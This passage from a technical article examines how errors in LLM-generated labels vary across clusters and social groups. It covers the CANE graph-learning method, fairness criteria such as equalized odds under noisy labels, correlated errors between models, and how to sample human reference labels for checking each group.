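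They trained a network, without labels, to summarise each item's features and links as a list of numbers. They then grouped items with similar numbers into clusters, using twice as many clusters as classes. A region in their study is therefore a set of similar items, which may not all be linked to one another. They compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's labels with the reference labels for each class within each cluster.

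The LLM correctly labelled 64.7% of the "Database" items in DBLP, but its accuracy ranged from 81.0% in the best cluster to 21.6% in the worst. On average across classes, the accuracy gap between a class's best and worst clusters was 14 percentage points in PubMed and 55 to 71 points in the other four datasets.

Some gap between the best and worst clusters would arise by chance, so Thapaliya and colleagues also calculated an *F* statistic, which compares the variation between clusters with the variation within them. *F* should be close to 1 if accuracy depends only on an item's class, but its averages ranged from 14.8 to 125.3. When they replaced the LLM's labels with artificial ones whose errors depended only on class, *F* was 1.1, so the clustering method had not created the pattern.

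The reason for the pattern is less certain. On average, 63% to 80% of a cluster's items belong to its main class. A database paper in a cluster of mostly data-mining papers may concern both subjects, so the LLM's label could be defensible. Some weak regions may therefore contain ambiguous items rather than items the LLM can't understand.

### How CANE trains without human labels

Thapaliya and colleagues developed a training method for these regional errors called Cluster-Aware Noise Estimation (CANE). It first chooses which items to send to the LLM, with a budget of 50 per class, or 350 of the 2,708 papers in Cora. CANE picks items from the dense centre of each cluster because LLMs tend to label typical items more accurately. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2023) found this in *Label-free Node Classification on Graphs with Large Language Models (LLMS)* by sorting 1,000 items by distance from the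 nearest cluster centre. Choosing typical items gives cleaner labels, but it means the LLM rarely labels unusual ones.

CANE then uses the first 40% of the labelled items to estimate how reliable the labels are in each region. For each of these items, it finds the labelled items that are linked or similar to that item and calculates the proportion with the same label. The average proportion for a given label in a given cluster is the reliability score, *R*. If papers labelled "database" in one cluster share that label with 80% of their neighbours on average, *R* is 0.8. Where there are too few items to calculate a score, CANE uses the average for the cluster or the whole graph.

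Agreement between neighbours is an imperfect sign of accuracy. On Citeseer, correct labels matched 79% of their neighbours' labels and wrong ones matched 25%, but on DBLP the figures were 55% and 41%. Agreement is misleading when neighbours share the same mistake. In one Cora cluster, 96% of the papers belonged to a single class, and the LLM labelled none of them correctly. It gave nearly all of them the same wrong label as their neighbours, so CANE overestimated the LLM's reliability there.

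Cui and colleagues also use agreement between linked items to decide whether to move an item's predicted class towards its neighbours' classes or away from them. They prove that replacing a share *η* of the labels at random shrinks the agreement beyond chance to (1 − *η*)² of its original value, so random errors make links look less informative than they are. The proof does not cover mistakes that neighbours share, which can increase agreement.

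Next, CANE trains a GNN on the LLM's labels and uses it to predict classes for unlabelled items. It adds a prediction to the training data only if the GNN's confidence exceeds a threshold, typically

base threshold + 0.3 × (1 − *R*)

With a base of 0.5, a prediction needs 53% confidence where *R* is 0.9 and 74% where *R* is 0.2, so unreliable regions will tend to gain fewer new training labels.

CANE then retrains the GNN and looks for labels that differ from the GNN's predictions. It replaces a label only if the share of labelled neighbours that support the prediction exceeds 0.5 + 0.5*R, where *R* is the reliability of the current label. This threshold is 95% when *R* is 0.9 and 60% when *R* is 0.2. CANE repeats the process until the labels stop changing, usually after two to four rounds, and then trains a final GNN on the result.

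A doubtful label thus keeps its full weight in training unless CANE replaces it, and CANE replaces doubtful labels more readily than others. Of 4,787 replacements in the experiments, 56.8% corrected a wrong label and 23.0% overwrote a correct one. The rest replaced one wrong label with another.

### How much CANE improves accuracy

Thapaliya and colleagues compared CANE with three earlier methods that also need no human labels. LLM-GNN, from Chen and colleagues, collects the LLM's stated confidence in its labels and can discard the least confident ones. DMA estimates one error pattern for each class across the whole graph. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Effective Label-free Node Classification in Text-Attributed Graphs* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCLE, which revises doubtful labels and also changes the graph's links. All four methods used the same annotator model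 and labelling budget.

The table gives overall accuracy in percent for LoCLE (the strongest of the three) and CANE. A graph convolutional network (GCN) weights neighbours by a fixed rule, while a graph attention network (GAT) learns the weights.

| Dataset | LLM's labels | GCN: LoCLE / CANE | GAT: LoCLE / CANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 65 | 73.6 / 75.9 | 72.2 / 75.1 |
| Cora | 68 | 79.8 / 75.0 | 75.2 / 75.6 |
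| PubMed | 88 | 81.7 / 81.9 | 81.1 / 81.8 |
| WikiCS | 67 | 72.7 / 72.7 | 68.9 / 74.9 |
| DBLP | 69 | 72.9 / 75.7 | 76.4 / 77.3 |

CANE beat LLM-GNN and DMA in all ten comparisons and LoCLE in eight. Its average lead over LoCLE was 2.2 points with GAT but only 0.1 with GCN, mainly because it lost on Cora. The lead was larger when labels were scarce, averaging 4.7 points with GCN at a quarter of the budget. CANE also beat LoCLE in eight of ten comparisons when the newer GPT-5.4 Mini supplied the labels, so the result doesn't depend on one old annotator model.

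The regional reliability scores explain only part of this lead. Removing them lowered CANE's accuracy by 0.49 points on average, and replacing them with one score per class for the whole graph lowered it by 0.45. Results typically varied by more than that between training runs. Calculating the scores from the reference labels made almost no difference, so even exact information about where the LLM fails would hardly help CANE without a better way to use it.

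Rare classes pose a further problem, because CANE needs several labelled items to estimate reliability for a class in a given cluster. On OGBN-ArXiv, a network of research papers in 40 classes, 97% of the combinations of class and cluster had too few labelled items. With four times as many labels, about 90% still did. So a rare class in a small cluster will often get an average score that mostly reflects other items.

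### Whether minority communities are affected

Thapaliya and colleagues warn that a GNN can reinforce the LLM's errors in weak regions, which would be unfair if those regions correspond to under-represented classes or communities. Their experiments don't test this, because the citation and web graphs contain no personal data and the paper reports the trained GNNs' accuracy overall, not by class or region. They measured uneven errors in the LLM's labels, but the harm to particular classes or communities is an inference.

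The inference is plausible because people in the same social group are often linked. *On Graph Neural Network Fairness in the Presence of Heterophilous Neighborhoods* (2022) analysed Pokec, a Slovak social network, and a smaller dataset of basketball players. In Pokec, 98.5% of people were in neighbourhoods where more than 60% of the links joined members of the same group, as were 93.7% of the basketball players. *Grad2Fair* (2026) points out that GNNs can also give predictions biased by gender or race without any LLM labels.

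Suppose that, in the 10,000-post example, each harmless post is linked to five other harmless posts by members of the same group and takes the majority label among them. If the false flags are random within each group, the vote reduces A's false positive rate from 4% to 0.06% and B's from 20% to 5.8%, though the ratio between the rates grows. But if B's false flags all fall on the 200 harmless posts that contain its dialect phrase, and those posts are linked only to one another, the vote flags about 99% of them. B's false positive rate then rises to 22%, while A's still falls almost to zero.

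No published study appears to have measured how LLM label errors affect social groups in a network. *LLM-GNN Co-Teaching for Few-Shot Graph Learning* (2026) warns that demographic bias can grow when an LLM and a GNN repeatedly train each other, but does not measure the effect. *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025), a review, mainly discusses how LLMs might make GNNs fairer.

Researchers could test the effect by training one GNN on LLM labels and another on human reference labels, then comparing their errors for each group. Some suitable networks already exist. *FairGE* (2026) used seven social datasets, including versions of Pokec that record people's region or gender. The test would also need text about each person for the LLM to label, and true classes known independently of the LLM.

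## Why unequal label error is unfair, and how fairness tests can miss it

When an annotator model makes more mistakes about one group, members of that group bear more of the consequences. These consequences depend on how people use the labels.

### Removed posts, wrong counts and worse services

If a platform deletes every post that a classifier flags, each false positive removes someone's legitimate speech. In the 10,000-post example, members of group B would lose 20% of their harmless posts, compared with 4% for group A.

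Such mistakes are likely with reclaimed slurs, which members of the insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested eight LLM-based systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five people from the relevant community. No system agreed reliably with the community's labels. All did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where nearly every system's agreement with the annotators was below chance. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

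WildGuard was built to screen conversations with chatbots, so that result is a poor guide to what a platform would see. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the annotators answered a question that began "Suppose the author is in-group", while the basic prompt gave the models no such context.

A classifier can also fail a group by missing hate aimed at it. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they removed too much content in some cases and too little in others.

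In research, label errors can produce a false finding about a whole group, even though nobody's post is removed. For example, the LLM's labels might wrongly make group B look more hateful than group A. Label errors can also cause a group to be undercounted. In the North Carolina data, Claude Haiku's labels would have understated the Black share of the sample by more than half.

Services can also work less well for people whose words a model misreads. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had LLMs label why school students got maths problems wrong. The models often labelled arithmetic slips as gaps in understanding. Automated tutors use such labels to choose feedback, and a human tutor warned that students who keep getting the wrong correction may decide "I'm bad at math." The study didn't compare groups of students or measure any effect on learning. But if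 a model misdiagnosed speakers of one dialect more often, those students would get worse teaching.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two widely used tests of whether a classifier treats groups equally. Let *Y* be an item's real category, *Ŷ* the classifier's prediction and *G* the group. Equalized odds requires

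P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = A) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G* = B), for both *y* = 1 and *y* = 0.

In other words, the groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. Equal opportunity is weaker. It requires only that people whose real category merits the better outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, have the same chance of getting it in each group.

Lenders usually code the better outcome as positive, so equal opportunity means comparing true positive rates. In moderation, "positive" means hateful, and the better outcome for the writer is that the post stays up. Equal opportunity for writers therefore means equal *false* positive rates. The LLM in the example fails this test, because 96% of A's harmless posts would stay up but only 80% of B's would. An auditor who copied the lending formula would compare true positive rates, find 90% in both groups,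 and pass the LLM.

Equal true positive rates guard against a different harm, hateful posts that stay up. This usually affects the targets most, so an auditor checking for it should group posts by whom they attack rather than by who wrote them. Equalized odds covers both harms if the auditor chooses the right groups for each.

Neither criterion guarantees correct counts. Suppose 10% of one group's posts and 20% of another's are hateful, and a labeller has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 4% for both groups. The labeller satisfies equalized odds, but it labels 12.6% of the first group's posts and 21.2% of the second's as hateful, so the measured gap is 8.6 points instead of 10.

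Hardt and colleagues rejected a simpler standard, demographic parity, which requires the classifier to flag the same share of each group. Even a perfect classifier fails it if the trait being predicted is more common in one group. A classifier can also pass if it flags people accurately in one group and at random in the other, as long as the shares match.

Equalized odds has weaknesses too. A classifier that never flags anything satisfies it perfectly, and the test can't show why error rates differ between groups. It also requires each item's true category, which projects that rely on LLM labels usually don't have.

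### The alternatives to LLM labels

Unequal error is a reason to avoid LLM labels only if the alternative is fairer, and human labels have biases too. For example, Sap and colleagues found that crowd workers' labels were linked to dialect. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) analysed 136,000 labels from 8,000 people and found that both these labels and those from LLMs playing human personas could vary with the backgrounds of the annotator and the target.

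The human labels that an LLM replaces often come from crowd workers, not experts. Nakamura and colleagues compared labels from LLMs and crowd workers with those from three doctoral students, and the LLMs agreed with the students more than the crowd workers did. This is good evidence about average quality, but the study didn't compare social groups, and the three students may all overlook the same things.

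An LLM may also serve a minority group better than older software does. LLMs beat surname dictionaries on many non-White names. In moderation, they are replacing Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Jigsaw, which is owned by Google's parent company. The service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so its users have to switch. Chance and Chang found that Perspective ranked near the bottom of their comparison on reclaimed slurs, but WildGuard ranked even lower, so a platform's handling of these slurs could get better or worse depending on which LLM it picks.

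Some LLM systems also take their policy from the prompt, which a platform can edit. When Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation, its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the rise to general leniency, because violation scores fell for derogatory posts too. But scores fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the model seems to have distinguished between the two to some extent. Adding definitions to the prompt improved three other systems and made two worse.

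These comparisons show that LLM labels aren't always less fair than what they replace, but they don't show what happens when the same few models label data for everyone.

### Whether different LLMs make the same mistakes

Suppose five platforms each wrongly remove 20% of group B's harmless posts. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five remove a given post is about 0.03%. If they all use the same LLM, the chance is 20%. The average number of removals per post is one in both cases, but with a shared model some people can't post their message anywhere. Researchers face a similar problem. If one model labelled five datasets, a finding that recurs in all five isn't five independent findings.

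Switching between LLMs helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

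The 33% baseline is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figure, because accurate models would agree on correct answers that the key marks wrong.

Most labelling tasks need a different measure. With only two labels, two models that are both wrong must agree, so what matters is whether they fail on the same items. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

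error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The overlap is the share of items on which both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would overlap on 82% of items if their errors were unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²). If they overlap on 91% instead, error consistency is 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for the models' probabilities and for cases where both models are wrong but give different answers. They found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

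Newer models show the same pattern in a labelling task. Cohn and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 the same 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. The models agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human reference labels at only 0.52 to 0.60. A majority vote of the three reached 0.57, no better than the best single model. The human judges left 21% of cases undiagnosed because the transcript gave too little information, while each model did so in only 9% or 10%. But all three models received the same instructions and worked examples, so the prompt may have caused some of the shared error.

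*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three LLMs had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

Other labelling studies found much less agreement. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), LLMs agreed with one another less than human coders did on all six features tested. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models given identical prompts assigned labels at significantly different rates, and one answered yes to almost everything in two of the categories.

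Shared errors are common but not universal, and they seem most likely among the strongest models. The most relevant evidence for minority groups is still Törnberg's dialect test, in which nearly all the models leaned in the same direction. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that standard statistical methods for combining annotators' labels assume unrelated errors, so they don't solve the problem.

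Kim and colleagues simulated how shared judgements among LLMs could affect hiring. Each firm used a randomly chosen LLM to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview at all, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of the applicants without interviews were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not all error, but any group that the models all underrate would be over-represented among them.

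For a single project, an LLM is still usually a better choice than human annotators if it makes fewer errors about a minority group. The case for using it is weaker when the same model, or several similar ones, will label nearly everything, because the remaining errors then fall on the same people each time.

### Fairness tests that use the LLM's labels as the answer key

Developers often have few or no human reference labels, so they may test a classifier against the annotator model's labels instead. This can overstate or understate how unfair the classifier is. The table shows three classifiers applied to the 10,000-post example, with rates for group A and then group B. The last is the student model from the earlier section, which learned to flag a phrase common in B's dialect.

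| Classifier | Real true positive rate | Real false positive rate | Apparent true positive rate | Apparent false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal real rates | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | 60% / 33% | 11% / 11% |
| Exact copy of the LLM | 90% / 90% | 4% / 20% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Student that learned B's phrase | 100% / 100% | 0% / 22% | 71% / 100% | 1% / 4% |

The first classifier treats the groups identically but appears to miss far more hate in group B. The LLM labelled 1,134 of group A's posts hateful, 810 correctly and 324 wrongly. The classifier flags 80% of the 810 and 10% of the 324, which is 680 posts, or 60% of the 1,134. In group B, the LLM labelled 270 posts hateful, 90 correctly and 180 wrongly. The classifier flags 72 of the 90 and 18 of the 180, or 33% of the 270. It correctly leaves most of the 180 harmless posts unflagged, but the test counts each of these as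 a miss.

A developer who tried to close this false gap would make the classifier flag more of B's posts. Even if the classifier caught every hateful post in group B, it would have to flag 40% of B's harmless posts to match A's apparent true positive rate of 60%. B's real false positive rate would then be four times A's.

The exact copy also appears fair because it matches the LLM labels used as the answer key on every post. The test therefore shows no errors in either group, even though the copy wrongly flags B's harmless posts five times as often as A's. The student that learned B's phrase appears more accurate on B's hateful posts than on A's, because the test counts it as right when it repeats the LLM's mistakes about B and as wrong when it corrects those about A.

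For the first classifier, the general formula is

apparent TPR = *v* × TPR + (1 − *v*) × FPR

where *v* is the LLM's label precision in that group, 71% for A and 33% for B. It assumes that the LLM's errors are unrelated to the classifier's predictions among items of the same real category and group. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) uses the same kind of mixture, and *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) explains that the weights are the chances of the real label given the observed one. Two groups can therefore have different apparent rates just because hate is rarer in one of them, even if the LLM's error rates are the same for both.

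### How large the hidden gap is

Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, give a formula for the real gap behind apparent equality. Let *ε*⁺ be the share of real positives that the labeller marks negative, and *ε*⁻ the share of real negatives that it marks positive. If a classifier satisfies equalized odds on the noisy labels, then

real TPR gap = |apparent TPR − apparent FPR| × |*ε*⁺ for A − *ε*⁺ for B|

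real FPR gap = |apparent TPR − apparent FPR| × |*ε*⁻ for A − *ε*⁻ for B|

In the 10,000-post example, *ε*⁺ is 10% in both groups, while *ε*⁻ is 4% for A and 20% for B. Suppose a classifier has an apparent true positive rate of 80% and an apparent false positive rate of 10% in both groups. By the theorem, its real true positive rates are equal, but its real false positive rates differ by 0.7 × 0.16, or 11.2 points. The 0.7 is the apparent true positive rate minus the apparent false positive rate. For the exact copy, that difference is 1, so the gap is the full 16 points. When the apparent rates are equal across groups, the real gap is therefore larger for a classifier that fits the noisy labels more closely.

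The proof starts by dividing the real positives into those with the right label and those with the wrong one:

TPR = (1 − *ε*⁺) × apparent TPR + *ε*⁺ × apparent FPR

This step assumes that once you know an item's noisy label, its true label gives no further information about the prediction. For example, the classifier must be as likely to flag a harmless post that the LLM wrongly flagged as a hateful post that the LLM correctly flagged. A classifier that exactly reproduces the LLM's labels meets this condition.

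The earlier formula instead assumes that the classifier treats a wrongly flagged harmless post like any other harmless post. It combines the real categories found among items with a given LLM label, so its weights depend on label precision. The theorem combines the LLM labels found among items in a given real category, so its weights are the label error rates. For the classifier with equal real rates, the formula from Wang and colleagues would give true positive rates of 55% for A and 31% for B, although both are really 80%.

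The theorem's assumption is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own description of label noise, in which labels flip at random within each class and group. With random flips, a classifier can't tell a mislabelled harmless post from other harmless posts by its content. Both assumptions can hold only if there are no label errors or the predictions are useless.

In one of the paper's invented examples, group A's labels are all correct and a quarter of group B's are wrong. A classifier appears to have a true positive rate of 50% in both groups, but its real rates are 50% for A and 67% for B. The formula in the proof would instead give 42% for B. The example still supports the main warning, that apparent equality can hide a real gap, but not the exact size of the gap that the theorem predicts.

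Student models trained on LLM labels probably fall between the two assumptions. Like the student that learned B's phrase, they tend to copy repeated errors, as the theorem requires, and correct random ones, as the mixture formula requires.

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) calculate the full range of possible results. They studied COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The available label is rearrest, which misses offences that the police never detect. They asked what would follow if White defendants reoffended as often as the records show Black defendants do, but the extra offences went undetected. For most ways of distributing those offences among White defendants, the racial gaps in the tool's error rates would be larger than the measured ones. For simplicity, they assume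 that the records for Black defendants are complete, which they call implausible.

Missing labels can also hide a gap. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decisions, such as loans, where the outcome is known only for people the decision-maker accepted. A system tuned to look fair on those people can learn to mask the real disparity. A fairness test that leaves out every post the annotator model declined to label carries a similar risk.

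### Enforcing equality on wrong labels

Developers can also train a classifier so that it must satisfy a fairness criterion on the training labels. Wang and colleagues tested this on Adult, a standard dataset of census records for predicting income. They randomly flipped 30% of the women's labels and left the men's correct. They then trained one classifier normally and another that was required to have equal true positive rates for women and men.

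| | Women: normal / constrained | Men: normal / constrained |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 97.1% / 96.4% | 92.4% / 98.3% |
| False positive rate | 53.4% / 78.1% | 46.8% / 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% / 88.3% | 80.4% / 73.0% |

The constraint narrowed the gap in true positive rates from 4.7 points to 1.8, but it made the classifier less accurate for both sexes. Accuracy fell more for men than for women, although all the men's labels were correct. The rates imply that about 89% of the women belonged to the positive class, so predicting that class for every woman would have been slightly more accurate for women than using the constrained classifier.

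Another of the paper's theorems explains why this happens. If two groups are identical except that one has random label errors, that group's labelled positives will include some real negatives. A classifier that treats the groups alike can then flag the same share of labelled positives in each only if it flags real positives and real negatives at the same rate, which makes it useless. Women and men in Adult are not identical groups, so the classifier kept some ability to tell the classes apart. *GFLC* (2025) lists several other studies in which enforcing equality on noisy labels reduced accuracy for the group with correct labels.

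In another test on Adult, Wang and colleagues corrupted men's and women's labels at different rates and required equalized odds to within two percentage points. Measured against the true labels, the gap was 8.4 points, and accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 83.8% after training on correct labels. On arrest data with four groups defined by race and sex, the gap was 12.9 points under a five-point limit, although training on correct labels still gave a gap of 5.9 points. The noise was artificial and often heavy, with up to 55% of a class mislabelled, so LLM labels would usually do less damage. But a developer with only the corrupted labels could not have seen that the gaps exceeded the limits.

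## Checking label quality group by group

A researcher can't tell from an LLM's labels alone whether it makes more errors on some groups than others, so they need human reference labels for some items from every group that matters. The best time to collect them is before training a student model or calculating any statistics, when rejecting the LLM's labels would waste little work.

### Choosing the groups and classes

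Which groups to check depends on how the labels will be used. The relevant groups are groups of writers if a platform will remove flagged posts, and the groups that posts attack if it relies on the labels to catch abuse. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to divide the human-labelled sample by every subgroup they plan to analyse, such as time periods or data sources. They also advise setting the required level of agreement in advance, based on the research question. Someone who picks the groups or the standard after seeing the results can usually find a choice that lets the labels pass.

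Checking many groups is expensive because each group needs enough human-labeled items from each class. At 200 labels for each combination of group and class, two groups and two classes require 800 labels, while ten groups with the same two classes require 4,000. Most projects can afford to check only the groups that a decision affects most and those, such as dialect speakers, for which other studies have found large errors.

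### How many items to label by hand

A simple random sample contains each group in proportion to its size, so it leaves small groups with too few items. If a group wrote 5% of the items, a sample of 1,000 includes about 50 of them. The 95% interval around a measured accuracy *p* extends about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

on each side, where *n* is the number of items. With 50 items and an accuracy of 85%, that is ten points, so the group's real accuracy could plausibly be 75% or 95%. For the other 950 items, the margin is about two points.

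Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) had the same problem with groups of raters in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*. When they sampled human politeness ratings at random, raters aged 50 or over supplied an average of only nine ratings per trial.

The remedy is to draw a fixed minimum number of items from each group. The table shows how many items each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in accuracy (80% power). The last column uses a stricter significance threshold, suited to ten comparisons.

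| Real accuracy in the two groups | Items per group, one comparison | Items per group, ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 85% | 690 | 1,160 |
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 340 |
| 90% and 70% | 60 | 105 |

A minimum of 200 items per group is therefore reasonable if a ten-point gap would matter, but the items should come from many people. If 20 people wrote ten posts each, and the errors on one person's posts have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 posts provide about as much information as 105 independent ones.

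Oversampling small groups distorts the overall figures unless the researcher weights each group by its real size. In the 10,000-post example, equal samples from groups A and B would give a raw accuracy of 88.2% instead of the correct 94.0%. Oversampling rare classes causes the same problem. Fang and colleagues recommend a sample with balanced categories, but it would contain far too many hateful posts, which would make the unweighted label precision look much too high.

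The items for the final check must also be kept separate from those used to write the prompt. A researcher who tries several prompts on the same items and reports the best score will overstate that prompt's accuracy, because the score is probably partly luck. Fang and colleagues suggest using 10–20% of the human labels to develop prompts, 40–60% to choose between them and 20–30% for the final test. At those proportions, 200 test items per group would require 670 to 1,000 human labels per group. A project that compares only two or three prompts could reasonably save more of its labels for the test.

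### Rates within a class

A sample of 200 posts may be enough to measure accuracy but far too small to measure a true positive rate. Of 200 random posts by members of B, about 20 will be hateful. If the LLM flags 18 of those, its measured true positive rate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 70% to 97%. The false positive rate is easier to measure because it is based on the other 180 posts, which are harmless.

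Some classes are too rare to check reliably. In *Not in My Backyard*, Karr, Herbst and colleagues (2025) collected human labels for 1,698 texts about homelessness, and only five were labeled "racist". Even if an LLM found all five, its true positive rate across all such texts could be as low as 48%.

Labelling more posts at random is an inefficient way to find positives. It would take about 2,000 posts by members of B to yield 200 hateful ones, and B wrote only 1,000. It is more efficient to draw separate samples from the posts the LLM flagged and the posts it didn't. If judges read 150 of B's 270 flagged posts and 150 of the 730 others, they should find about 50 hateful posts among the flagged ones and two among the rest. Each flagged post in the sample represents 1.8 posts, while each unflagged one represents 4.9. The estimated true positive rate is 90% with those weights, compared with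 96% without them.

This design measures label precision well, but its estimate of the true positive rate depends on very few posts. If the judges found four hateful posts among the unflagged ones instead of two, the estimate would fall to 82%, and if they found none, it would rise to 100%. A researcher who cares mainly about missed cases should spend more of the budget on unflagged posts.

### Whose judgement counts

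A larger sample won't help if the judges misread a group's language in the same way as the LLM. If the task depends on what a phrase means in a dialect, some of the judges must speak that dialect. If the task is to measure harm, the judges should include people the posts target. A platform applying a written rule needs judges who know the rule and dialect speakers who can tell them what the posts mean.

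Judges from different groups may disagree, and a majority vote then favours the largest group. If 10% of the available judges belong to group B, a random panel of three has a B majority only about 3% of the time. Researchers should therefore keep each judge's label and record the judge's group. In the data that Mehrotra and colleagues used, ratings of offensiveness differed by age, gender and education. For example, raters under 30 gave 5 out of 5 for offensiveness to a comment telling someone to stop defending a women's studies degree, while most raters aged 50 or over gave it 1.

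*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal test of whether an LLM can replace a human judge. The test draws three human labels for each item, then replaces one with the LLM's label and compares agreement in the all-human panel with agreement in the mixed panel. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. An LLM passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. For example, if the all-human panel's alpha is 0.60, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.56.

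With a standard prompt, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. About 100 items were often enough, but only for a single verdict on the whole sample. On DICES-350, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings from a diverse pool of people, four LLMs passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since an LLM with a 90% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only about a quarter of the time if the tests were independent. Still, passing with all raters pooled doesn't guarantee that an LLM represents each group.

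When judges from a minority group are hard to recruit, a researcher might ask an LLM what that group would think. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 online comments. It had LLMs estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the groups' own answers. For women, a single LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

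That is less impressive than it sounds, because when a group is evenly split over a comment, the average of four people's labels is typically off by 25 percentage points. Asking more people reduces this error, but asking the same LLM again barely helps, because it gives nearly the same answer each time. The LLM's error also grew as the group became more specific, and was generally larger for less common racial groups. Human judges beat most of the LLMs at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Amin and colleagues add that some decisions need the participation of the people they affect, however accurate the estimate. The LLM's estimate of a group's opinion may also contain the same error as its labels, in which case checking one against the other wouldn't reveal it.

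Giving the LLM a persona doesn't reliably help either. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) had four LLMs label tweets as sexist or not, with and without a persona that specified gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | English: no persona / persona | Spanish: no persona / persona |
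|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 / 47 | 43 / 43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66 / 64 | 64 / 58 |
| GPT-4o | 76 / 75 | 75 / 77 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 79 / 78 | 81 / 80 |

Most of these differences are too small to mean much with about 350 tweets per language. The reference label was a majority vote among six people, so the test doesn't show whether a persona matched the group it was supposed to represent. Mehrotra and colleagues tested that more directly with GPT-5.2 and three age groups. Personas did better on politeness than on offensiveness, where the confidence intervals from persona prompts contained the group's real average only 13% of the time, and never for people aged 35 to 49.

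Mohammadi and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that demographics explain only about 8% of the variance in human labels, which would make the choice of judges seem unimportant. The variance is 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between individual annotators and 0.30 between languages, and a model of this kind adds a fixed residual of 3.29. The 8% is that residual's share of the total. Individual annotators account for 13%, and the calculation doesn't show how much of that is due to demographics.

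### Comparing error rates and coverage

The basic test is a separate confusion matrix for each group, with an interval around each rate. It shows which kind of mistake is more common in which group, but not why. It also misses errors that the human judges also make and problems in any subgroup the researcher didn't examine separately.

Researchers who use LLM labels to estimate how common each class is should also compare the share of items the LLM puts in each class with the share in the reference labels. Karr and colleagues did this for six LLMs. Qwen 2.5 7B's average F1 score was about ten points below GPT-4.1's, but the model overstated the share of texts opposing nearby shelters or housing by 27.4 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for GPT-4.1. Even when the shares match, the labels may be inaccurate, because equal numbers of false positives and misses cancel out.

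Researchers should also compare labelling coverage between groups. This requires no human labels, because they can count refusals and unusable replies across the whole dataset. An LLM may also label an unrepresentative part of a group, as when Claude Haiku labelled an unusually young set of Black voters, and equal coverage doesn't rule this out. The human-labelled sample should therefore include items that the LLM declined to label, so that researchers can see how they differ from the rest.

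### Matched texts

Matched texts, like those in Törnberg's audit, show whether changing the dialect or a name changes the label when the content stays the same. This comparison doesn't require human reference labels, but someone who speaks the dialect should write or check the texts. It is best to base the texts on real items in the dataset and send each version to the LLM separately.

Only pairs with two different labels are informative. Suppose the label changes from "harmless" to "hateful" in 30 of 200 pairs when a writer puts the post into B's dialect, and changes the other way in ten. The share of flagged posts then rises by ten percentage points. McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of change, gives a *p*-value of about 0.002. If equal numbers changed in each direction, the labels would be unstable but wouldn't favour either dialect.

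This test can't show which of the two labels is wrong. It also misses errors caused by subject matter. For example, if members of B more often quote insults to condemn them, the LLM may flag those posts in either dialect. A confusion matrix would count those errors, so the two tests work best together.

### Relating errors to personal characteristics

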